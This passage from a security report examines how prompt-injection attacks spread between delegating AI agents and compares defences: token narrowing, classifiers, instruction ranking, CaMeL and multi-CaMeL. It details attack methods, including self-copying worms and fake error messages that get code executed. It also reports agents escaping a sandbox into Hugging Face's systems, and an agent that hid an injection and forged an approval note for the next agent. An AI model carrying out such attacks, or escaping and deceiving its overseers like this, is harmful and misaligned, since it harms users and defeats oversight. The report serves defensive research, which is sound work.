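Narrowing protects the firm from C more than from B, which still has its own wider credential. Spending limits are also a problem because each one applies only to its own credential. B could give a €1,500 credential to each of ten hotels, and each would pass the check even though together they allow €15,000 in charges. The same hotel could also charge €480 twice. Credentials can identify the trip a charge belongs to but can't track total spending, so the payment service has to keep a running total for the whole trip.

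### Proposals for a common format

Agents from different companies can use these methods together only if the companies agree on a format. The main proposals differ in which part of the chain they cover.

South and colleagues (2025) extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards many websites use for login. Their framework uses one token to identify the user, a second to identify the agent and a third to delegate limited permissions from the user to that agent. They also want users to be able to describe permissions in ordinary language, which software would translate into rules a computer can enforce. This covers the first hop well, from the employee to A, but the later hops, where the user is absent and the agents have different owners, are harder.

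AGNTCY's task-based access control works at the other end of the chain, where an agent uses a tool. An administrator lists by name the tools an agent may call and can mark some as needing approval. When an agent tries to use one of those, the system sends a notification to a registered device, showing a person the caller, the recipient and the tool. The system checks its rules at each call, so a rule change applies to the next call without waiting for a token to expire. It already enforces all this, but the permissions belong to the agent and stay the same from one job to the next.

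AGNTCY also wants each permission to apply to a single task, narrow at every hop and expire when the task ends. Its example token combines the nested actors of token exchange with a key fingerprint, an A2A task identifier and a specific action on a specific resource. Nobody issues such tokens yet. The rules for validating them are unfinished, and so is the link between an approval in AGNTCY's system and A2A's "authorisation required" state.

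The third missing piece is a named action for a gateway to check, and it probably matters most to an overseer. An MCP request contains a tool name that a gateway can compare with a list, but an A2A message does not. B sends C some text, such as a request for a room for three nights, and C's model works out what to do. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the skill, actions and resources it intends to use. The declaration could only reduce what the sender may already do, because otherwise B could gain new powers just by declaring them.

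Two other proposals rely on verifiable credentials, signed statements that an agent can present to strangers. A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets a remote agent request them during a task. For instance, C might ask for proof that the traveller works for a firm with a corporate rate. The extension is experimental, and its maintainers warn that it may change in incompatible ways. Budzyn and colleagues would issue credentials just before a task and have them expire when it ends. They would use a shared ledger to publish the agents' keys and the credentials' status, though they acknowledge that the ledger does not make an issuer trustworthy.

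Several IETF drafts try to fill the gaps in token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve a delegation path from one exchange to the next. They differ in whether the recipient learns about every agent, some of them or only the current one, and in whether it can verify the path. The choice matters commercially because, for example, a travel agency may not want a hotel to know which corporate clients use it. The draft's April and June versions were addressed to different IETF groups, and the June version expires on 17 December 2026 unless renewed.

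*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a single structure for the list of actors that would work across several types of token. An earlier 2026 text of the draft also covers how to tie tokens to the keys of previous actors as well as the current one. The first numbered version was set to expire on 1 November 2026. The draft covers only how tokens represent a delegation and leaves whoever deploys it to decide whether the delegation was justified.

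Both are drafts by individuals, which anyone may submit. The OAuth working group has adopted two others that AGNTCY mentions, which makes them more likely to become standards. The first, Transaction Tokens, carries an unchangeable record of a chain of calls, but only within one organisation's systems or a similar area of shared trust. The second, Client ID Metadata Documents, is for chains that cross between companies. An agent normally has to register with each partner's authorisation server before it can get a token, so registrations multiply as adapters did before shared protocols. Under this draft, an agent uses a web address as its identifier and publishes its public keys there, so a server can look it up without prior registration. MCP's July revision already recommends this method.

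The hotel also has to decide whether to trust the information the firm's server provides about its employee, which is harder than registration. Token exchange sets no requirements for that trust, and a separate individual draft on sharing authorisation information between domains is still in progress. For now, the firm and the agency would do better to agree on a token format in their contract than to wait for a standard, and to start with tokens that have a narrow audience, a short lifetime and a spending limit that the payment service enforces.

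### Problems that remain with perfect tokens

Even when every token in the chain is valid, narrow and tied to the right key, the tokens can restrict which actions B takes but can't make B choose well among them. B may book a flight that costs €300 more than a better one because the airline pays the agency a higher commission. The booking is within the spending limit and goes to the right city, so it passes every check.

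An agent can also cause harm without being dishonest. Budzyn and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands a harmless request and delegates an unsafe action to an agent with more privileges. The second agent is then a confused deputy, even though nobody attacked it. If it uses only the authority passed down with the request, the misunderstanding does less damage, because the first agent has less authority to pass down.

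AGNTCY argues for task-bound permissions by citing a cybersecurity evaluation by OpenAI. Agents that were supposed to solve a benchmark escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw. While looking for anything that would help, they reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY attributes this to tying authority to an agent instead of a task. The case only partly supports that explanation, because narrower credentials might have limited where the agents could go after escaping, but no token would have fixed the flaw that let them out.

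Permissions are also much less specific than intentions. The employee may want a quiet room near the venue at a price the finance department will accept, but the token has a scope called "room.book" and a limit of €480. AGNTCY acknowledges this gap in its own design. A person who approves a request can see the original objective, but it is written in ordinary prose, and no server further down the chain can check a call against it. A more detailed scope helps only with conditions a computer can measure, such as dates and prices. The firm could have a language model compare each action with the objective, but an attacker might be able to mislead that model too.

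Systems usually handle both problems by asking the user, and agents with narrower permissions have to ask more often. The flight, the room, the guarantee and a later change of dates could each produce a request, and each further agent in the chain can add its own. An employee who has approved nine reasonable requests is unlikely to read the tenth carefully. AGNTCY's approvals also run on a short timer, which could encourage quick answers. A dishonest agent could exploit this by sending several harmless requests before a harmful one.

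A single approval for the whole trip, up to €2,000 and valid for a day, would spare the employee most of these interruptions, and a signed payment mandate could record exactly what the employee agreed to. But the agents would have more freedom within that limit. The firm can reasonably accept this for a refundable hotel room, since it can cancel a bad choice. It can still require separate approval for actions it can't undo, such as buying a non-refundable fare or sharing a copy of the employee's passport.

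## How injected instructions spread from agent to agent

A token limits what Agent B can do with the firm's money, but it does not affect the text B reads. Suppose the hotel's agent returns a room description with a hidden instruction. B's language model may obey the instruction, using only valid permissions. B may also copy the instruction into its report to Agent A, whose model then reads it. Passing an instruction on in this way is called propagation. It requires each agent to obey the text and to produce output that makes the next agent obey it.

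### Why labelling the sender is not enough

A2A labels each message as coming from the client or the remote agent, and MCP labels tool output as tool output. An agent's software can keep these labels in the prompt because AI companies train their models on markers that separate the operator's instructions, the user's requests and tool output. A model is supposed to treat tool output as information and never follow instructions in it.

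Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge the source of a text largely by how it sounds. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which source the model attributes a text to. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different source markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested the probes on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the model took them as reasoning. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as coming from the user.

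This confusion predicts whether an attack works. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In another test, agents had to summarise a web page that contained a fake command to upload a file of secrets. Most models almost never obeyed the command, but when the page also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, every model obeyed in 56% to 70% of attempts. The models tested are no longer current (the newest are from the GPT-5 family), but the finding explains why a correct label offers so little protection. A model may override the label because of how the text is worded, although ordinary program code can enforce it.

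### Five routes through the trip

| Route | Example from the conference trip | How long the instruction lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | A copies part of a poisoned conference web page into its request to B | Usually until the task ends |
| Returned result | C's room description reaches B, and B's itinerary carries it to A | Usually until the task ends |
| Shared context | An outsider adds a message to the conversation A and B are using | As long as B keeps the history |
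| Stored memory | B saves a false "booking rule" from C and applies it to other customers | Until someone deletes it |
| Protocol crossing | A tool returns the text to B over MCP, and B forwards it over A2A | As long as the receiving agent keeps it |

An injected instruction can therefore travel in either direction along a delegation chain. It can also start earlier, in the text of an agent card, or enter through an A2A conversation, because A2A has no rule for who owns one. As *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) points out, these attacks cross the same boundaries that agents must cross for legitimate coordination, so an operator can't simply close those boundaries.

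Passing text from one protocol to the other can hide where it came from. Suppose B searches the agency's hotel database through an MCP server, and a hotel has put an instruction in its listing. B's software can identify the listing as a tool's output, but when B's model works the listing into a message to A, that information is lost unless B deliberately keeps it. Without it, A receives a message from an authenticated travel agency, with no sign that the instruction came from the hotel.

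In the other direction, C can turn B into a confused deputy. If text that C sends over A2A persuades B's model to make a payment through MCP, C has in effect used a tool it could not call itself. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), which named this kind of attack, attributes it to security models that each assume their protocol operates alone. The payment system may correctly accept B's call, and B's A2A connection may correctly authenticate C, but nobody checks whether C should be able to cause a payment.

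### The first worms

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi gave the first well-known demonstration of propagation, using email assistants. They named the study Morris II, after the 1988 worm. The assistants stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting replies. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an assistant automatically stored a hostile message, later retrieved it, and obeyed its instruction to copy the whole text into the next email, along with sensitive details from the victim's own mail. The recipient's assistant then stored that email, so the message could spread without anyone clicking on anything.

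The researchers tested this with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The experiment ran in a closed system and depended on software that stored and retrieved strangers' mail without the user's approval.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, extended the attack to agents that send messages to one another. One agent read documents and passed its findings down a line of other agents, such as a strategist, an editor and a writer, all running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker planted an instruction in a document for each agent to abandon its task, carry out the attacker's and repeat the instruction in its output. This self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages than when every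 agent saw all of them. An attack that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising the attack but also copied it more accurately, and overall the attack worked better on GPT-4o.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents met in random pairs. One compromised agent reached every resident in an average of 4.7 rounds when the town had 10 residents, and in about 11 rounds when it had 50. But this version of the attack also manipulated the score agents used to decide which memories were important. Without that manipulation, the number of compromised agents soon fell to zero, because the instruction had to get back into an agent's prompt at the right moment and most memories don't.

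### An error message that gives orders

An instruction doesn't need to copy itself to pass through several agents. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked the reports that agents send back about their work. They used three popular open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, in which specialised agents work together on a user's request. The simplest attack goes as follows:

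1. The user asks for the contents of a file.
2. The coordinating agent sends the request to an agent that reads files.
3. The file contains a fake error message, which claims that the file has to be run as a program before anyone can read it.
4. The file-reading agent reports this message as if it were a real error.
5. The coordinating agent tries to solve the problem and tells a third agent to run the file.

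The third agent runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. A malicious web page got the frameworks to run harmful code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models, and the attack succeeded every time against some combinations of model and framework. Older forms of injection almost never worked on the same systems. This attack seems to work because the fake error arrives as a report from a trusted agent. Triedman and colleagues call this a case of Hardy's confused deputy.

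Refusals by individual agents did not reliably help. In one run, the code-writing agent refused to produce anything malicious. The file-reading agent then wrote the malicious script itself as a warning, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and another agent executed it.

The agents in these experiments all belonged to one user and ran in one framework. Over A2A, the same trick would use the task's status. Agent C could report that a booking had failed and that B must first send a copy of the traveller's passport to another address. B's program code would correctly recognise a failed task, and its model would try to fix the failure.

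### A conversation that bought ten shares

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack over A2A. A financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio delegated a request for market news to a malicious research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant drew the financial assistant into a conversation.

In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked the financial assistant a series of harmless-looking questions. Between the original request (row 10 of the financial assistant's log) and the final answer (row 28), the financial assistant gradually gave away its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant added requirements to the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user never asked for. The developers' interface showed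 all of this, but a normal chat window would probably have shown only the market news.

Unit 42 says that the attack does not reveal a flaw in A2A and would affect any protocol in which agents remember a conversation. Strictly speaking, that is right, since A2A deliberately lets a remote agent ask for more information. But this feature also lets a hostile agent try several times and adapt each attempt to the last answer. If each of five attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 41% of the time. Unit 42 gives no success rate for its two demonstrations, so they show only that the attack is possible.

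Unit 42's comparison with MCP is less convincing now, because the owner of an MCP server can put an agent behind it. Unit 42 considered MCP less suitable for this attack because its servers usually hold no conversation and don't run on language models, which is true of a typical tool.

### Instructions that wait in files

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, published in September 2026, has the most detailed measurements of propagation so far. It studies personal assistants that have private memories and no connection to each other, but whose users exchange documents. One assistant reads a poisoned report and stores the attacker's instruction in its memory. Days later, its user asks for an unrelated document, and the assistant puts the instruction into it. A colleague's assistant reads that document, and the cycle repeats.

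The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and households with 3 to 12 people each and ran each one twice per model. The attacker controlled one document at the start. The attacker's goals ranged from spreading a preference for a soft drink to making assistants repeatedly run chosen software. In the table, hop 1 is the step from the planted document to the first assistant.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs that reached hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 4 |
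|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

The first hop was easy with every model, but the models differed more in how reliably they passed the instruction on. Many chains of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants stopped only because the simulation ended. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that each further hop succeeded 98% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 71% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna.

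The test conditions behind these results favoured the attacker. The researchers optimised the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of its cost, when about a fifth of attempts survived to the second hop. All the assistants in each simulation ran on the same model. The attack also relied on a web service, run by the attacker, that inserted a fresh copy of the instruction into each new document the assistants sent it. Without this service, the instruction's wording deteriorated as assistants summarised and paraphrased it. Blocking unknown web addresses would therefore stop the version of the attack that produced these results.

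In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents met in pairs and could only exchange text. After each meeting, the software erased the agents' conversation and kept only their files. The researchers used a program that repeatedly altered the attack text and kept the versions that spread best, which produced instructions that survived ten hops between agents. The successful ones usually required agents to copy the text exactly. When agents retold a message in their own words, it often kept spreading but gradually lost its original content. For example, one text advocating American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on.

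Agents in this set-up were much more likely to pass the instruction on if they had saved it in the file that describes their character and goals. The software adds this file to the model's standing instructions at the start of every session. Agents with the attack text in that file passed it on in 55% of encounters, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere, mostly because the latter never brought it up. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that writes itself into a configuration file for this reason. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that a file's usefulness to an attacker depends on the point at which it enters the prompt, and that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one in these systems.

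If B remembers nothing between tasks, it can still obey C's instruction and pass it to A, but it can't pass it to later customers. If a travel agency gives B a memory shared by all its customers, an injected instruction in one hotel listing can reach every firm that books through the agency.

### How resistant current models are

The models tested in *Mind Viruses* varied widely in how susceptible they were to the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass it on even when the researchers placed the attack directly in the model's standing instructions, and warned the other agent instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4, a capable model, was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic employs or funds the researchers, and one of its models did best, but another did poorly. Agents with a coding job often forgot to pass the instruction on, and agents that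 believed they were on social media trusted messages less.

Other tests suggest that the newest models rarely follow ordinary injected instructions. Willison reports on an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, in a mode that screens each action. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the attempts were independent, this would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but they used only 72 different scenarios, which the testers had fixed in advance. In another case, a developer invited the public to email an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to steal a secret from it, and about 6,000 attempts failed.

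These results are hard to compare with the propagation studies. A fixed test measures how often known attacks work, while *Share-Borne AI Virus* measures what an attacker can achieve by trying thousands of versions against one model. GPT-5.6 Luna also looked resistant early in that search. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI thinks injection can probably never be eliminated completely. Curbing propagation doesn't require eliminating it, because a spreading attack has to succeed at every hop. If a better model halves the chance of success at each hop, the chance of getting through four hops falls by a factor of 16.

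### What has happened outside the laboratory

Security researchers have found flaws of this kind in real products. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word alter a user's draft and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then affect the next person who used it as a source. Willison notes that Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix, but that no available measure covers the whole class of attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. In a case involving Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, a public agent with few privileges could trigger a privileged one. All three cases show that an attack was possible, but they are not evidence that a criminal used one.

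Moltbook, a social network where strangers' AI agents mixed freely, had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak in early 2026. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 posts with injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours, though this is a count of attempts, whether or not they worked. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages on the site but no evidence of a very successful one. They also built a local copy of Moltbook, where their usual method failed to produce a message that spread. Unrelated posts diluted the attack, and agents that did repost it weakened it further. They had moderate success only with a hybrid that used an ordinary malicious program to rewrite the agents' files.

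Agents have also written injections without an attacker telling them to. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report by OpenAI that, while it was training its models against attacks, instructions emerged that copied themselves into emails, files and chat messages. OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tools. In a more serious case, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents Internet access for a hacking test in July 2026. Willison recounts that an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It hid an injection for coding agents in a bug report and left a fake message telling the next AI agent that the change had already been approved. When a suspicious outsider tested the code in an isolated environment, the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The attempts otherwise failed, and the institute knows of no real harm.

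None of these cases involved an injected instruction spreading through the agents of several organisations and causing damage. Palo Alto Networks had not seen its A2A attack in use either. This is weak reassurance about the future, because few organisations have connected their agents to strangers' agents. Victims also might not notice such an attack. In the financial assistant's case, the user would still have received the market news they requested.

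### When an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number *R*, the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same calculation works for agents. Let *k* be the number of uncompromised agents that a compromised agent reaches, and *p* the probability that each of them obeys the instruction and becomes able to pass it on. Then

*R* = *k* × *p*.

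If a compromised agent reaches 4 others and *p* is 0.3, then *R* is 1.2. Ten compromised agents lead to an average of 12 new ones, those to about 14, and so on. If *p* falls by half, *R* is 0.6, and each generation is smaller than the last. Starting from one agent, the average size of the whole outbreak is then

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first.

The threshold for spread is *R* = 1. In terms of contacts, Papadopoulos and colleagues find that an instruction tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/*p* others, or more than 3.3 when *p* is 0.3.

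An outbreak can die out even when *R* is above 1. With four contacts and a *p* of 0.3, the first agent fails to compromise any of them in 0.7⁴, or 24%, of cases. Other outbreaks end after a few generations, and in total about 60% die out on their own. An attacker can improve these odds by starting in several places. With five separate attempts, the chance that all of them die out is only about 8%.

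The calculation assumes that every compromised agent reaches the same number of new agents, that each contact has the same independent chance of success, that there are always more agents to reach, and that nobody intervenes. Real networks break all of these assumptions:

- **Contacts vary.** In *Share-Borne AI Virus*'s largest simulations, with 30 assistants each, 53% of compromised assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the spread. The conference trip has a similar shape. The employee's assistant may deal with one travel agency, but the agency deals with hundreds of firms and hotels.
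- **Agents run out.** Early in those simulations, *R* was between 1.3 and 2.1. It fell below 1 as fewer uncompromised assistants remained.
- **The probability changes.** Paraphrasing can weaken an instruction from hop to hop. A hostile agent that keeps trying can raise its chance of success with each victim.
- **Failures are not independent.** An average *p* of 0.3 could mean that three agents in ten run a model that always obeys and the rest run models that never do. If the vulnerable agents mostly dealt with one another, *R* among them would be close to 4.
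- **Files outlast agents.** One document in the simulations kept compromising new readers for 41 time steps and directly or indirectly caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory does not help for long if the assistant then reads the same document again.

The simulations also suggest that the spread is limited by how often clean assistants encounter the attack. An assistant that read a document containing the attack adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read contained it. The number of compromised assistants therefore grew fairly steadily, by about one every two time steps, instead of multiplying.

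### What a shared standard adds

A standard most clearly increases *k*, the number of contacts. The travel agency's agent can reach many more hotels when it doesn't need a private adapter for each one, and an injected instruction can reach them too. If *k* in the example doubles to 8, *R* rises from 1.2 to 2.4.

A uniform format might also raise *p*, because an attacker can write one instruction that refers to features every A2A agent has, such as its list of known agents or its way of asking for more information. This effect is probably small, because a language model can follow a request in almost any format, and the instructions in *Share-Borne AI Virus* spread through ordinary documents without any protocol between the assistants.

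Similarity between agents' models could matter more, though a protocol doesn't decide which model an agent uses. The few cloud platforms that have built in A2A also sell access to popular models, so agents that connect through it may well share a weakness. Nearly all the experiments gave every agent the same model, so their results are a poor guide to mixed networks. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an attack developed on one model often worked on others, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent using a model that resists the attack would stop it from passing to later agents in a chain.

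A shared format also makes filtering easier. To bring *R*, the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise, below 1, filters have to stop more than 1 − 1/*R* of the transmissions that would otherwise succeed. If a standard doubles the number of contacts and so raises *R* from 1.2 to 2.4, that threshold rises from 17% to 58%. The standard is then safer than private links only if it improves filters enough to make up the difference, or gets many more operators to use them.

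No published study has compared the same attack on the same agents over A2A and over private links. *Prompt Infection* and the work of Triedman and colleagues used links inside a single system, *Share-Borne AI Virus* used documents, and Unit 42 used A2A without a comparison. On present evidence, a standard probably increases the number of agents an instruction can reach much more than it increases the chance of success with each one. The increase in reach is still small on the open web, which has only a few hundred valid agent cards, but it could grow quickly inside large companies and on platforms that connect many agents by default.

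## Limiting the spread of injected instructions

An injected instruction has to get past every agent on its route, so even an imperfect defence slows its spread if enough agents use it. When Agent B receives a message from Agent C, B's software can check the message's format, scan it for suspicious text, choose which model reads it, and limit what B can do afterwards. Defences that depend on a model's judgement work well against known attacks but much less well against attackers who keep revising their text. Defences enforced by ordinary code are more reliable against such attackers, but they make agents less flexible.

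### Fixed fields instead of prose

The simplest way to keep instructions out of a message is to leave no room for them. C might answer a request for a room with two paragraphs about the view and the breakfast, but B needs only this:

```json
{
  "check_in": "2027-03-08",
  "nights": 3,
  "room_type": "double",
  "total_eur": 465
}
```

A2A can carry such a reply as structured data. B's code checks that the dates match the request, that the room type is one of three agreed values and that the price is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and it discards any reply that fails. Only 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 different replies from C can pass, and none of them can contain an instruction to forward a passport. The format provides this protection as long as no model reads a field that the code hasn't checked.

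The form can't carry information it has no field for, so the employee can't ask for a room away from the lift, and C can't warn that the restaurant is closed. A "comments" field would solve both problems, but it would also let injected instructions through unless B's code shows the comments to a person without giving them to a model. The two companies also have to agree on the form in advance. Hotels and airlines have long done this for ordinary booking software, but part of the appeal of agents is that strangers can work together without agreeing on a form first.

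### Scanning messages for injected text

If a message has to contain prose, B can run it through a classifier, a small model trained to recognise injected instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers against an attacking program that used a language model to revise its text after each attempt, based on the classifier's verdict and confidence score. The program succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the classifiers and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

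Many of the successful texts looked like office procedures. One claimed that company policy required staff to delete a certain file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A classifier strict enough to catch such a sentence would also block many genuine messages, and combining several classifiers did not solve the problem. A real attacker might not see the confidence scores from B's classifier, but could test texts on a copy if that classifier is publicly available.

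A more elaborate detector, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the injected text. The attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the detector worked. An attacker who did know added a condition that switched the injected instruction off during the second run, and succeeded 95% of the time.

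Detectors are easy to install, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic's own tests also suggest that safeguards outside the model can help. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

### Training models to rank their sources

AI companies also train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's and to ignore instructions that arrive through tools. They give the model conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way, the model's score on conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its science and mathematics results did not get worse, but a general preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

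Companies report their models' resistance to injected instructions in system cards, the safety reports they publish at release. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result until then on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, attacks failed more often in direct chat than through tools and outside content. The security vendor NeuralTrust gives the robustness scores of the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as 1.000 for connectors to outside services and 0.910 for function calls, which agents use to act.

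Public contests were once tougher than the tests reported in the cards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models largely resist those attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from Gray Swan's contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

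Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes about which wordings work. In 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a Gemini model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The call was usually harmless, so the model could not resist the attack just by recognising danger. The researchers switched off all defences outside the model.

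| Target model | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

The attacking agents in these tests ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When they ran on weaker Gemini models instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted almost every attack within 150 attempts. A model that looks safe today may therefore become less safe when attackers get a better model, even if nobody changes the one being attacked.

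*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on browser agents. The original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five models. The rate against Sonnet 5 was 8% when the attacker wanted it to change something, such as a setting, but 41% when the attacker only wanted to alter its answer. The lower rate offers little protection in a chain of agents, because B can pass an instruction on to A just by including the attacker's text in its answer.

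### CaMeL: planning before reading

Another approach is to assume that any model that reads hostile text may obey it, and to limit what obeying can achieve. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and uses tools and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes its parts.

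Suppose B uses CaMeL and A asks it for a double room costing at most €480. B's planner model might write this program:

```python
reply = ask_hotel("Double room, 8-11 March")
price = read(reply, "total price in euros", int)
if price <= 480:
    book_room(hotel="C", nights=3, limit=480)
else:
    ask_customer(price)
```

1. The planner writes the program after reading A's request and the descriptions of B's tools. It has seen nothing from the hotel.
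2. An interpreter, which runs the program line by line, sends the question to C. It stores C's answer as `reply` without showing it to the planner.
3. The interpreter gives the answer to the quarantined model, the one without tools, and asks for a whole number.
4. It tags that number with its source and with a list of who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, a policy in ordinary code inspects the tags on the values involved and allows or refuses the call. For example, it could refuse to send the employee's passport number to anyone outside the list of permitted readers.

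If C's answer contains a hidden instruction, the quarantined model may follow it and return a false price. The instruction can't add a line to the program, because the planner has already finished writing it. But false data can still affect whether B books the room or asks the customer. Researchers call this branch steering.

CaMeL can't handle a job whose steps appear only in the untrusted text, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. If the employee tells A to follow the registration instructions on the conference website, the planner would have to write the program before having those instructions. The planner also needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance.

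### Why secure agents can form an insecure chain

CaMeL protects a single agent, but an injection can still spread between agents that each use it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrates this with three connected CaMeL agents. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator got the data from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise it, and put the summary in its request to a notification agent. An instruction planted in the database remained in the summary, and the notification agent's planner treated it as part of a trusted request. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

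The coordinator and the database agent followed the same programs they would have followed without the attack. The untrusted text became trusted when it crossed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if a system has more than one agent and any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will lead an agent to build another agent's instructions from that data. The proof assumes only that users can ask agents to use their tools and pass the results on.

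The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. The sender's interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instruction part, which goes to the receiving agent's planner. The data part holds everything that came from tools, and its contents never reach the planner. For the summary, the notification agent's planner would receive only an instruction to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient.

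The researchers tested this with five models and 949 attack cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the averages are weak evidence of how well these defenses would stop a determined attacker. There is stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL in how the remaining attacks worked, since all those that got past separate CaMeL agents relied on boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL is designed to prevent.

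The protection substantially lowered task completion rates. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the rate for separate CaMeL agents was 21.6 percentage points lower on average than for unprotected ones, and 13.4 points lower with the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point with the strongest models. Most failures occurred because an agent needed a step that its program didn't contain, which only became clear partway through the task. Sometimes an agent returned data for the wrong machine or period, and the program used it anyway.

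In the conference trip example, the result differs between replies and requests. A can treat the whole itinerary that B returns as data, whatever software B runs. But B has to treat at least part of A's request as instructions, and it can't tell whether A wrote a sentence or copied it from a conference web page. B therefore needs A's cooperation. Multi-CaMeL provides this by having every agent run an interpreter, but the travel agency can't check which interpreter the employee's firm runs.

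### Labels that stay attached to data

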